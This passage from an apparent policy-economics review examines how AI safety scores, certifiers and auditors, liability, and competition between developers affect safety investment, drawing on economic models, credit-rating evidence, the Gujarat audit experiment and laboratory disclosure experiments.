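It may be easier to strengthen the reward for unscored safety. In the worked example, suppose courts start to award larger damages for harm on the unscored dimension, which raises p_u from 2 to 2.5 while p_m rises from 2 to 3. Unscored safety then stays at 1.33, and scored safety still rises to 2.33. In general, p_u has to rise by θ times the increase in p_m to prevent any loss of unscored safety. A score can therefore work better with a liability rule than alone.

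Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could similarly give unscored safety work its own team and a protected budget. They found that restrictions on what workers do can substitute for bonuses when an employer can't measure performance well. A law that requires a minimum amount of unscored safety work would apply the same idea.

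### Three models of competition in AI

The multitask model has a single developer and represents competition only through the size of p_m. Three models from 2026 include the rivals. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies companies that build competing products on one provider's AI model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two developers that choose when to release a system that may be unsafe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) model the race to AGI.

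| Model | Who observes safety | Who bears the harm | What competition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | The provider and the companies that buy from it | Companies that use the model pay for accidents | Makes these companies invest more in safety than a cartel would, while the provider may invest too little |
| Choi and colleagues | Nobody for certain before release, and each firm keeps its test results private | Society, with the firm paying part of the cost as liability | Can cause premature release, or make each firm wait for the other to go first |
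| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rivals respond to a commitment to caution if they find it credible | Everyone, including firms that left the race | Moves resources from safety to speed |

### Companies that build on the same model

Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that add a chatbot built on one provider's language model. If the chatbot gave a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency would lose reputation or pay a penalty. The provider pays nothing for accidents. It decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add more safety training before they compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, and everyone knows how safe each chatbot is.

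Competing agencies are more careful than they would be if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains much less. Suppose that accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, and that the agencies' products score 0.5 on a scale from unrelated (0) to identical (1). Tsoy's formulas then imply that two competing agencies each use about 15% more safety data than they would if they coordinated, and that five each use about 53% more.

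But adding agencies doesn't necessarily make the chatbots safer. In the same example, each agency uses about 17% less safety data when there are five agencies than when there are two, because it has fewer sales and so saves less by preventing accidents. The effect reverses when there are so many agencies that the provider does all the safety training, because one round of its training serves them all.

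The provider cares about safety only because it can charge more for a safer model, and it gets only part of the gain in bargaining. Suppose it receives half the gain through a flat subscription fee, its training transfers moderately well to the agencies' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and the agencies still do some training themselves. The provider then collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

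This shortfall may not make the finished chatbots less safe, because each agency adds training until its chatbot reaches a fixed target. For the same reason, if a ranking led the provider to do more, the agencies would do that much less, and the chatbots would be no safer until the provider's work alone exceeded their target. Platform rankings usually score the provider's model, so a better rank may overstate the improvement in the products that people use.

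Tsoy assumes that everyone can see how safe the model is. If the agencies couldn't tell how much safety training the provider had done, their fees couldn't depend on it, and a provider that cared only about current profit would do the minimum. A credible score would give it a reason to do more. This is probably the clearest theoretical route from disclosure to safer models, though it works only for the dimensions the score covers.

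### The rush to release

In Choi and colleagues' model, safety depends on when a developer releases its system. The developer can release it immediately, or test it privately for one period and release it only if the test finds no danger. Immediate release shows everyone whether the system is safe. If a developer releases early and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

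Suppose that each of two developers has a system with a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that the two risks are independent. A safe system earns $100 million per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its developer $1 billion in liability. If both release at once, they split these profits and liabilities. Private testing reveals every danger, and an early leader with a safe system keeps 70% of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these expected profits over two periods:

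| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $49.5 million | $33.3 million |
| Developer releases early | $55.7 million | $44.5 million |

Each developer earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn $44.5 million each. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom. If both had waited, each would have earned $5 million more, and nobody would have used an unsafe system.

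The result depends on how much of the market the leader keeps. At 60%, each developer prefers to match its rival's choice to wait or rush, so both may still rush if each fears the other will. At 55%, both wait. Rushing is also more likely when the two systems are similar, because if one is safe, the other probably is too. The developers are then more likely to share the market, which makes an early lead more valuable.

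Competition can also cause too much delay. When private testing is unreliable and the systems are very similar, each developer wants the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both may then wait even though their joint profit would be higher if they released early.

Buyers in this model don't compare safety scores, but Choi and colleagues note that the leader's larger share may partly come from customers' preference for proven safety. The early system has survived a period of real use, while the newcomer's may still be risky if testing is imperfect. Customers who care about safety could therefore make the rush worse, because a record of safe use is the only public evidence they have. A credible public score for testing before release might let a cautious developer show that its system is safe without rushing to market. In the example, the score would have to reduce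 the leader's share from 70% to about 55% to rule out the rush.

Choi and colleagues cite a related model that gives reason for caution about this idea. In the model, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, disclosing private information can either ease or worsen a premature rush to invest. The model has no safety risk, so it doesn't show which effect would dominate in AI.

### Why the models disagree

The models' results differ mainly because their assumptions differ about what a firm gives up to be safe. In Tsoy's model, safety training costs money but doesn't delay the chatbot or make it less useful, and it lowers the cost of accidents. A firm that wants to beat its rivals therefore has a reason to invest in safety. In the AGI race, money spent on safety can't be spent on speed, and whoever arrives first gets the largest reward. Choi and colleagues hold the quality of the technology fixed, so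 the only precaution is to wait, and a firm that waits can lose out to rivals. They name investment in safety as an important extension.

Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors that become rarer with more training data, such as bad booking advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. His results therefore don't contradict the AGI race model's prediction about disasters.

Even for ordinary accidents, Tsoy's favourable result weakens quickly when other people bear the harm. In the example where accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, an agency chooses an amount of data proportional to the square root of the cost it bears per accident. If it bears only a tenth of the harm, it uses 32% as much data as it would if it bore all of it, and has about 3.2 times as many accidents. A perfect score wouldn't change this, because the agency already knows how safe its chatbot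 is.

Tsoy also finds that strong competition can push agencies to invest more in safety than is best for "market welfare", which is profits plus what consumers gain from the product. In the example with moderately similar products, this happens when there are more than seven agencies. But market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the result is weak evidence that competition could make AI too safe.

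Liability can make a developer take account of harm to strangers, and Choi and colleagues calculate how large it should be. Suppose a safe system gives consumers $3 of benefit for every $1 of profit, and an unsafe one does $4 billion of harm. If the developer has no rivals, liability for a quarter of the harm, or $1 billion, brings its decision into line with society's. Full liability would make it too cautious, since it would pay for all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. But in the example with two developers, the liability is already $1 billion, and they still rush.

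Liability is of little use against a disaster that would destroy the developer along with everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider policies that change the race itself, such as merging firms or regulating their resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many firms are racing. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reported that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can then spend more on safety as well as capability. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support regulation because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

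### Disclosure to rivals

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor joined. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask what prevents such a pause. In their model, two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. Continued development may cause a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits, even if one of them has already stopped.

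If its rival's technology stood still, a firm would continue developing its own as long as its profits' annual growth rate exceeded the annual risk of disaster. For example, if further development raised its profits by 20% a year, it would accept a disaster risk of up to 20% a year. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

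If firms learn of a rival's decision too slowly, they may both continue until there is a disaster. If they learn of it quickly enough, and some further assumptions about profits hold, they always stop eventually. How far they overshoot on average is then at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Disclosing that a laboratory has stopped training more dangerous models can improve safety even without customers, but it requires different information from a safety score. A high score for refusing harmful requests is little evidence that a laboratory has stopped such training. Evidence that it has stopped gives a rival a reason to stop as well, whereas in Ding's example a warning about a dangerous capability makes the rival speed up, because it suggests that the laboratory is ahead.

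The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to stop. In a version of the model where the risk stays constant over time, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race until disaster if each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Detecting a rival's stop faster can then make an immediate stop harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, an immediate stop becomes possible again.

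## Certifiers: who produces the score and who pays

In the models so far, a score exists and buyers can trust it. But someone has to run the tests, and someone has to pay for them. A hospital group that wants a chatbot can't test it itself, and has little reason to believe a developer that grades its own model. Testing therefore often falls to a certifier, which may earn more by revealing less than it knows if sellers pay its fees.

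### A certificate that reveals almost nothing

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asked what a profit-maximizing certifier with no competitors would reveal. In his model, sellers know their own quality. The certifier announces its fee and what it will report, and each seller decides whether to apply. Buyers can see who applied.

Suppose again that models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay $1 for each point they expect. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its fee works like any other disclosure cost, and developers that score below twice the fee don't apply. The certifier earns the most by charging $25. Half the developers then apply, so it earns an average of $12.50 per developer in the market.

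The certifier can earn almost four times as much as it did from exact scores by selling a certificate that shows only that the developer applied. Suppose it charges $49 and every developer buys one. Buyers then learn nothing about a certified model's score, so they pay $50, the value of an average model. They assume that a developer without a certificate has the worst possible model, and offer it nothing. Even a developer that scored 95 therefore buys the certificate, because it ends up with $1 instead of nothing.

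In Grossman's model, sellers have to reveal everything because buyers are suspicious of those who stay silent. In Lizzeri's model, the same suspicion lets the certifier charge for a certificate that reveals nothing about quality. If some products are worse than useless, the certifier does reveal whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, but a pass means only that the product is worth having. The certifier rejects the rest because certifying them would lower the price of every certified product, and so the fee that sellers will pay.

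This result depends on sellers knowing their own quality. A developer that doesn't know how safe its model is reveals nothing by skipping the test, so buyers still pay it the average price and it has no reason to pay a fee. AI developers often lack this knowledge about rare or catastrophic failures. However, *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) shows that a certifier can profit even from uninformed sellers if buyers can't see who has taken the test.

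Suppose a model is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, so an untested one sells for $50. A certifier offers a free test and charges $49 to publish the result. If the result is good, the developer can publish it and keep $51, which beats $50. If it is bad, the developer can stay silent. Every developer therefore takes the test, and buyers conclude that any model without a published result has failed. The certifier now earns $24.50 on average, and developers earn $25.50 instead of the $50 they would have earned if nobody had offered the test.

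The information in this example is accurate, but it doesn't make any model safer. Haghpanah and colleagues conclude that a profitable certification industry isn't in itself evidence that certificates benefit anyone.

### When developers choose how safe to be

A certificate that reveals nothing about safety becomes worthless if safety depends on what developers spend. All certified models then sell for the same price, so no developer gains by making its model safer, and the certifier has nothing good to certify. The certifier therefore has to reveal some information. Albano and Lizzeri (1997) found in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* that a monopoly certifier in such a market raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves. The published version, *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, adds that the certifier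 can earn its maximum profit with anything from full disclosure to noisy grades.

A model in *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows where the shortfall comes from. Suppose a safe AI model is worth $100 to a buyer and a risky one is worth nothing. A developer chooses the probability e that its AI model will be safe, at a cost of 62.5e² dollars. If buyers could see whether the AI model was safe, the developer would maximise 100e − 62.5e² and choose e = 0.8. If buyers can't see this and nobody certifies it, the developer spends nothing on safety and e = 0.

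Now add an honest certifier that charges a fee f. Only developers with safe models pay it, because a certificate of failure is worthless. Each developer therefore maximises (100 − f)e − 62.5e², which gives

e = (100 − f)/125.

The certifier's average earnings, fe, are highest when f = 50. The probability of a safe model is then 40%, compared with 80% if the certificate were free. The fee works like a tax on safety, since developers pay it only if their models are safe. A platform or public body that covered the cost of testing would remove this tax.

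### Competing certifiers and rating shopping

Competition can drive out uninformative certificates. If a second certifier offers exact scores for $20, the developer that scored 95 can switch and keep $75, instead of the $1 it keeps with the $49 certificate. Once the best developers leave, the average score among those still buying the $49 certificate falls, so the next best leave too. Lizzeri showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

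But sellers in Lizzeri's model can't take a test in secret and hide the result. When sellers can do this, having more certifiers gives them more results to choose from. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that published ratings can then be too high even if every rating agency is honest and right on average.

Suppose a model's true score is 70, and each certifier's test is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or too low. With one certifier, the average published score is 70. With two, the developer can publish the higher score, which is 80 unless both tests come out low, so the average is 75. With five, the average is 79.4. The inflation depends on how much certifiers disagree. If their errors were only 2 points, the best of two tests would average 71.

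Skreta and Veldkamp tried to explain why complex financial products received inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis. Annual issues of one such product, collateralised debt obligations backed by other structured finance, grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. When assets are simple, agencies nearly agree, and issuers publish every rating because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. When assets are complex enough, ratings differ, and issuers benefit from shopping for the best one. An issuer may even prefer a more complex asset because it offers a wider choice of ratings.

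Shopping misleads only buyers who don't allow for it. A customer who knew that a developer had run five tests and published the best score could subtract 9.4 points from it. In Skreta and Veldkamp's account, investors didn't realise that assets had become more complex, so they trusted ratings because of their past record. Evaluators' methods for testing AI safety vary widely, so certifiers probably disagree a lot. The tests are also newer than bond ratings, so buyers have little past record to judge them by.

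*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. An agency that is paid only if the issuer likes the rating has a reason to inflate it. Because issuers can shop around, investors do worse with two agencies than with one. The paper recommends that issuers pay before they see the rating and that agencies publish every rating they produce.

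Under the second part of this remedy, a developer that must publish every result may order fewer tests, unless a law or platform also requires a minimum set. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, identify another problem. Certifiers usually hide the names of failed applicants because sellers want them to, and rating agencies have accepted a "break-up fee" for a rating the issuer declined to publish. Sellers can therefore try the toughest certifier first and move down if it rejects them. The paper finds that making certifiers reveal rejections helps sellers as a group but leaves buyers less well informed. A likely reason is that a seller who fears public rejection goes straight to an easier certifier, whose approval means less.

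These papers disagree about transparency partly because they make different assumptions about buyers. In Farhi and colleagues' model, tests are accurate and buyers already allow for the chance that a product certified by an easy test has failed a harder one. Bolton and colleagues include investors who take ratings at face value. If many AI customers take safety scores at face value, the case for publishing every result is stronger.

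### Why many certificates are pass-or-fail

Certifiers often measure quality precisely but report only whether a product passed. Lizzeri showed that a certifier may do this for profit, but most environmental quality labelling schemes come from nonprofits, which don't have that motive. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) showed that even a certifier that aims only to inform the public may do so best by withholding exact scores, because more sellers then apply.

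Suppose applying costs each developer $40 per user in time and effort. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers that score above 80 apply, and buyers can't tell the other 80% apart. If it reports only whether a model scored above 50, a certified model sells for $75 and an uncertified one for $25. The $50 difference exceeds the $40 cost, so half the developers apply.

The certifier can do even better with what Harbaugh and Rasmusen call an "honors" scheme, which gives a plain pass to middling products and exact scores to the best. In the example, models that score above 40 pass, and those above 80 also get their exact score. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in buyers' estimates under each scheme.

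| What the certifier reports | Error if applying costs $10 | Error if applying costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 2.6 points | 20.7 points |
| Pass above 50 | 14.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Pass, plus exact scores at the top | 1.3 points | 10.3 points |

Exact scores beat a simple pass when applying is cheap, and lose to it when applying costs more than about $31.

Real labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels in the same data did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five compulsory labels are a small sample, though, and governments may choose to require labels where quality is easiest to measure.

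The same reasoning predicts that a voluntary AI safety certificate will use a pass mark. An outside body that grades developers without their cooperation, as the Future of Life Institute does, can publish finer grades because it doesn't need to attract applicants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat quality as fixed, so their comparison leaves out the main drawback of a pass mark for a race to the top, which is that a developer gains nothing by raising its model's score from 60 to 75 unless the pass mark lies between those scores.

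Imprecise grades may also make corruption less tempting. If a certified model sells for $100 and a failed one for nothing, the developer of a risky model would pay a bribe of up to $100 for a certificate. If grades are so imprecise that a model with the higher grade sells for $70 and one with the lower grade for $30, the developer would pay at most $40. Pollrich and Wagner show that some certifiers can stay honest only by giving imprecise grades, because their future fees aren't worth enough to make them refuse the larger bribe.

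In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2022) found that a monopoly certifier with a very precise test may charge so much that only some sellers buy it. A regulator that wanted the public to learn as much as possible would prefer a less precise test that every seller buys and discloses.

### What credit ratings show

Credit ratings offer the longest record of sellers paying for their own grades. A rating estimates how likely a company or government is to repay its debt, and companies with better ratings can borrow more cheaply. The agencies originally charged investors. In the early 1970s they switched to charging the companies they rate, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

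Moody's began charging companies for ratings before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while it still charged investors. After it began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing its client.

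Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting default after they started charging companies, and reinterpreted the rise in S&P's ratings in light of this. Companies may share more information with an agency they pay. Investors can also bias ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned toward their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

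Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch, a smaller rival, grew. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in the median industry in 1997, but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare changes in the incumbents' ratings across industries between 1995 and 2006.

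The incumbents' ratings rose where Fitch gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the figure fell to one in nine and the evidence was weaker. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that bond buyers demanded.

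The largest change was in how well ratings predicted default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with S&P's riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with its safer "investment" grades. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Rating shopping can't easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the more likely cause. Accuracy earns an agency future business, and a new competitor reduces how much of it the agency can expect.

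Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so something else about the industries where it grew could have caused the changes. Becker and Milbourn checked whether defaults there had become harder to predict, and found that companies' accounts predicted default as well as before. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relationship between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

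Evidence from other markets is also mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022) reports that across 26 countries from 1994 to 2019, Moody's and S&P gave stricter corporate ratings where they held more of the market. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the two agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after gains by DBRS, another rival. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study finding that the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurers more informative.

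Competition among certifiers may therefore help or harm, and the effect could depend heavily on how soon their mistakes are discovered. Becker and Milbourn point out that a bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating. Stock analysts, by contrast, make short-term predictions, and one study found that competition improves their work. By this reasoning, competition should work better for AI test results that outsiders can quickly disprove, such as a finding that simple tricks don't make a model produce banned material, than for estimates of rare disasters.

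### The Gujarat audit experiment

Unlike the credit-rating studies, a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat was able to fully separate the effect of who pays from other changes. Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each factory normally chooses its auditor and pays it directly.

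For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change how auditors were selected and paid at a randomly chosen half of 473 factories over two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians returned to a random sample of the factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

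Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

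The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the usual system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator.

The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, for example. The reports also went to a regulator that could shut a factory down, and customers played no part. The trial is strong evidence that independent auditing can improve both reports and behaviour, but it doesn't show that customers would have rewarded the cleaner factories.

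### Who chooses, pays and checks AI auditors

In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters (December 2026) reported that the largest AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories normally did.

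The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from Schellman, a private auditing firm. The standard covers matters such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. It doesn't set a safety score that a model must reach, so two certified developers can sell models that differ greatly in safety.

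For certificates of this kind, the International Organization for Standardization writes the standards but doesn't issue the certificates. Private firms compete to sell them, and accreditation bodies check the firms. As Asseyer and Weksler describe for ISO 9001, an older quality management standard, the result is pass or fail. The company chooses and pays its certifier, so the certificate's reliability depends heavily on how closely the accreditation bodies check certifiers.

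An evaluator that takes no payment from developers can still depend on them in other ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced models have dangerous abilities, doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it often relies on them for early access and confidential information. In its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

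The Future of Life Institute doesn't need such approval, but it sees mostly public material. Microsoft can test the models it hosts without asking their developers for a score, but it also profits from selling those models.

Credit rating agencies can rate an ordinary company without its consent because its accounts are public. Becker and Milbourn note that issuers of complex structured products, by contrast, could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information. AI developers are more like these issuers. Outsiders can send requests to a released model, but only the developer can show them an unreleased one or its internal safety records. Giving evaluators a right of access could therefore increase their independence as much as changing who pays them.

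A version of the Gujarat system for AI might charge every large developer a levy, use the money to pay evaluators a fixed fee, and assign evaluators to developers at random. A second team would repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests should be easier than in Gujarat, because developers can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Random assignment would be harder. There are few large developers and few evaluators with the skills to test their models, so an evaluator may hope that a lenient report will lead to other work from the same company. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, American regulators stopped accounting firms from selling consulting services to companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would solve part of this problem. Dranove and Jin also describe how American motor vehicle departments anonymously test emissions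 inspectors, because some garages pass failing cars to attract customers. An AI regulator could similarly give evaluators a model with a known fault and see which of them report it.

### Film-style ratings

Kevin Frazier, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, proposes voluntary AI ratings like the American film ratings that tell parents whether a film suits children. The film industry created its ratings in the 1960s, when local theatres enforced vague and varying moral codes. Frazier sees a similar problem in conflicting state AI laws, which small developers may struggle to follow. Developers could submit their products to an independent evaluator and receive labels such as "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" or "expert-verified for legal or medical contexts".

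Frazier expects critics to call this "self-serving certification theater" and suggests several safeguards. The criteria would be public. A council of developers, regulators, consumer advocates and academics would govern the system, and its members would serve short, staggered terms. State attorneys general could use existing consumer protection law against companies that misrepresent their ratings. Texas's attorney general has already settled with Pieces Technology after investigating the company's accuracy claims about its AI tool.

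These safeguards would make it harder for a few companies to write lenient criteria, but they would do less to address rating shopping or payment. Frazier doesn't specify who would choose or pay each product's evaluator, or whether evaluators would publish failures. Under a voluntary system, a developer that expects a bad rating can also choose not to be rated.

The comparison with films is also imperfect. Parents can judge whether a film's rating was fair by watching the film, and their complaints soon reach the people who set the rating. But they may never notice a rare but dangerous fault in a chatbot labelled "child-safe". The label may still be useful for common, visible faults such as sexual content.

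Frazier suggests that a rating would also reduce developers' liability. That would encourage them to take part, but it could weaken safety on dimensions the rating doesn't cover. In the earlier example where a new ranking halved unscored safety, the developer would stop doing unscored safety work if lower liability also cut the reward for it from 2 to 1.5.

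## Experiments and surveys: how buyers respond to scores and to silence

Unraveling works only if buyers assume the worst about a seller that stays silent. Market records can't easily show whether buyers reason this way, because a seller may also stay silent to avoid the cost of disclosure or to keep a secret from rivals. Laboratory experiments can remove those other motives.

### A game with hidden numbers

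Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the players at random and drew a number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with all five numbers equally likely. The sender saw the number and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number.

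Receivers earned more the closer their guesses were to the true number, and senders earned more the higher the receivers guessed. Whatever the true number was, a guess of 2 earned the sender 17 points and a guess of 3 earned 57. The sender is like a developer with a test result, and the receiver is like a customer. If people reason as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers who see no report guess 1.

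Some players kept the same role throughout, while others switched roles at random. One group of switching players also learned the true number and their own earnings after each round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
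| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders reported almost all the high numbers, but only about half or fewer of the 2s. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed well below 3, the average of all the numbers, so they knew that silence was bad news, but they underestimated how bad. Without feedback, their guesses were as high as if 40% of them had treated a silent sender as average and the rest had judged silence correctly. In the earlier calculation, sellers facing that share of naive buyers could hide any score below 29 out of 100.

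Because receivers guessed too high, a sender with a 2 earned more on average by hiding it. Senders seemed to understand this. When Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards what receivers had guessed, their answers were accurate on average. Receivers were less accurate about senders. In the groups without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was about 42%. Carelessness over small sums probably doesn't explain the mistake, because receivers did about as badly in an extra task with ten times the payoffs.

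Jin and colleagues told receivers that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report. A platform that prints "developer declined to publish" beside a model would therefore help customers who overlook a missing score, but it might do little for those who notice the omission and misjudge what it means.

### What corrects the mistake

Feedback after each round corrected receivers' tendency to overestimate silent senders. In the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the sender was silent, almost exactly the true average of 1.46. Senders responded, and by the last five rounds they reported two thirds of the 2s and all of the 3s. Players in fixed roles without feedback were still guessing 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

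Playing the sender made little difference without feedback. Many people who hid their own low numbers didn't suspect other senders of doing the same.

Jin and colleagues also tried something closer to a public information campaign, and found that general statistics didn't replace direct experience. After the 45 rounds, they showed the players who had switched roles how often senders in their session had reported each number, then ran five more rounds. Among players without feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 before they saw these figures and 2.17 afterwards, although the true average was about 1.6 both times.

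Buyers of AI get this kind of experience with everyday qualities such as clear writing, but rarely with uncommon failures such as dangerous advice. So they are likely to stay naive longest about silence on these failures.

### Several scores and several sellers

AI developers usually have results from many tests and can choose which to publish. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, compared the one-number game with a version in which the sender had two numbers and could report both, one or neither. In theory, a sender who reports only one number must be hiding a 1.

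Senders disclosed more bad news in the two-number version, reporting 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17% in the one-number version. They expected receivers who saw only one of the two numbers to become more suspicious. But receivers' guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3 in both versions, as if they inferred nothing from silence.

This gives some support to standard lists of tests, since a developer that has published five of six results may publish the sixth for fear of how the gap looks. The effect may not last, though. It arose because senders expected suspicion that receivers didn't have, and developers that watch their sales closely might notice that a gap barely reduces them.

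Competition between sellers also has mixed effects. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that competing sellers disclosed more, but that buyers became more naive, which cancelled out the benefit. Just describing the market as competitive made buyers less sceptical. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to people taking more risks when they feel protected. In other laboratory work, competition left buyers better off because sellers disclosed more, even though buyers were no better at interpreting silence.

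In Levin and colleagues' model, rivals disclose less than a monopolist because they undercut each other's prices. Buyers made bids in Penczynski and colleagues' experiment, so that mechanism was probably absent, which may explain why the results seem to contradict the model's prediction.

### A simulated market with bad AI systems

A published score must also change what people choose. Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026). Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. They could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned £0.10 for each correct answer.

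Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label from a simulated test. All the good systems had high labels, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did well on the test but failed in use because they had poor training data.

The design implies the following chances of a correct answer when someone picks at random from all the systems and when they pick at random from those with high labels.

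| Bad systems out of ten | Picks from all ten systems | Picks from those with high accuracy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

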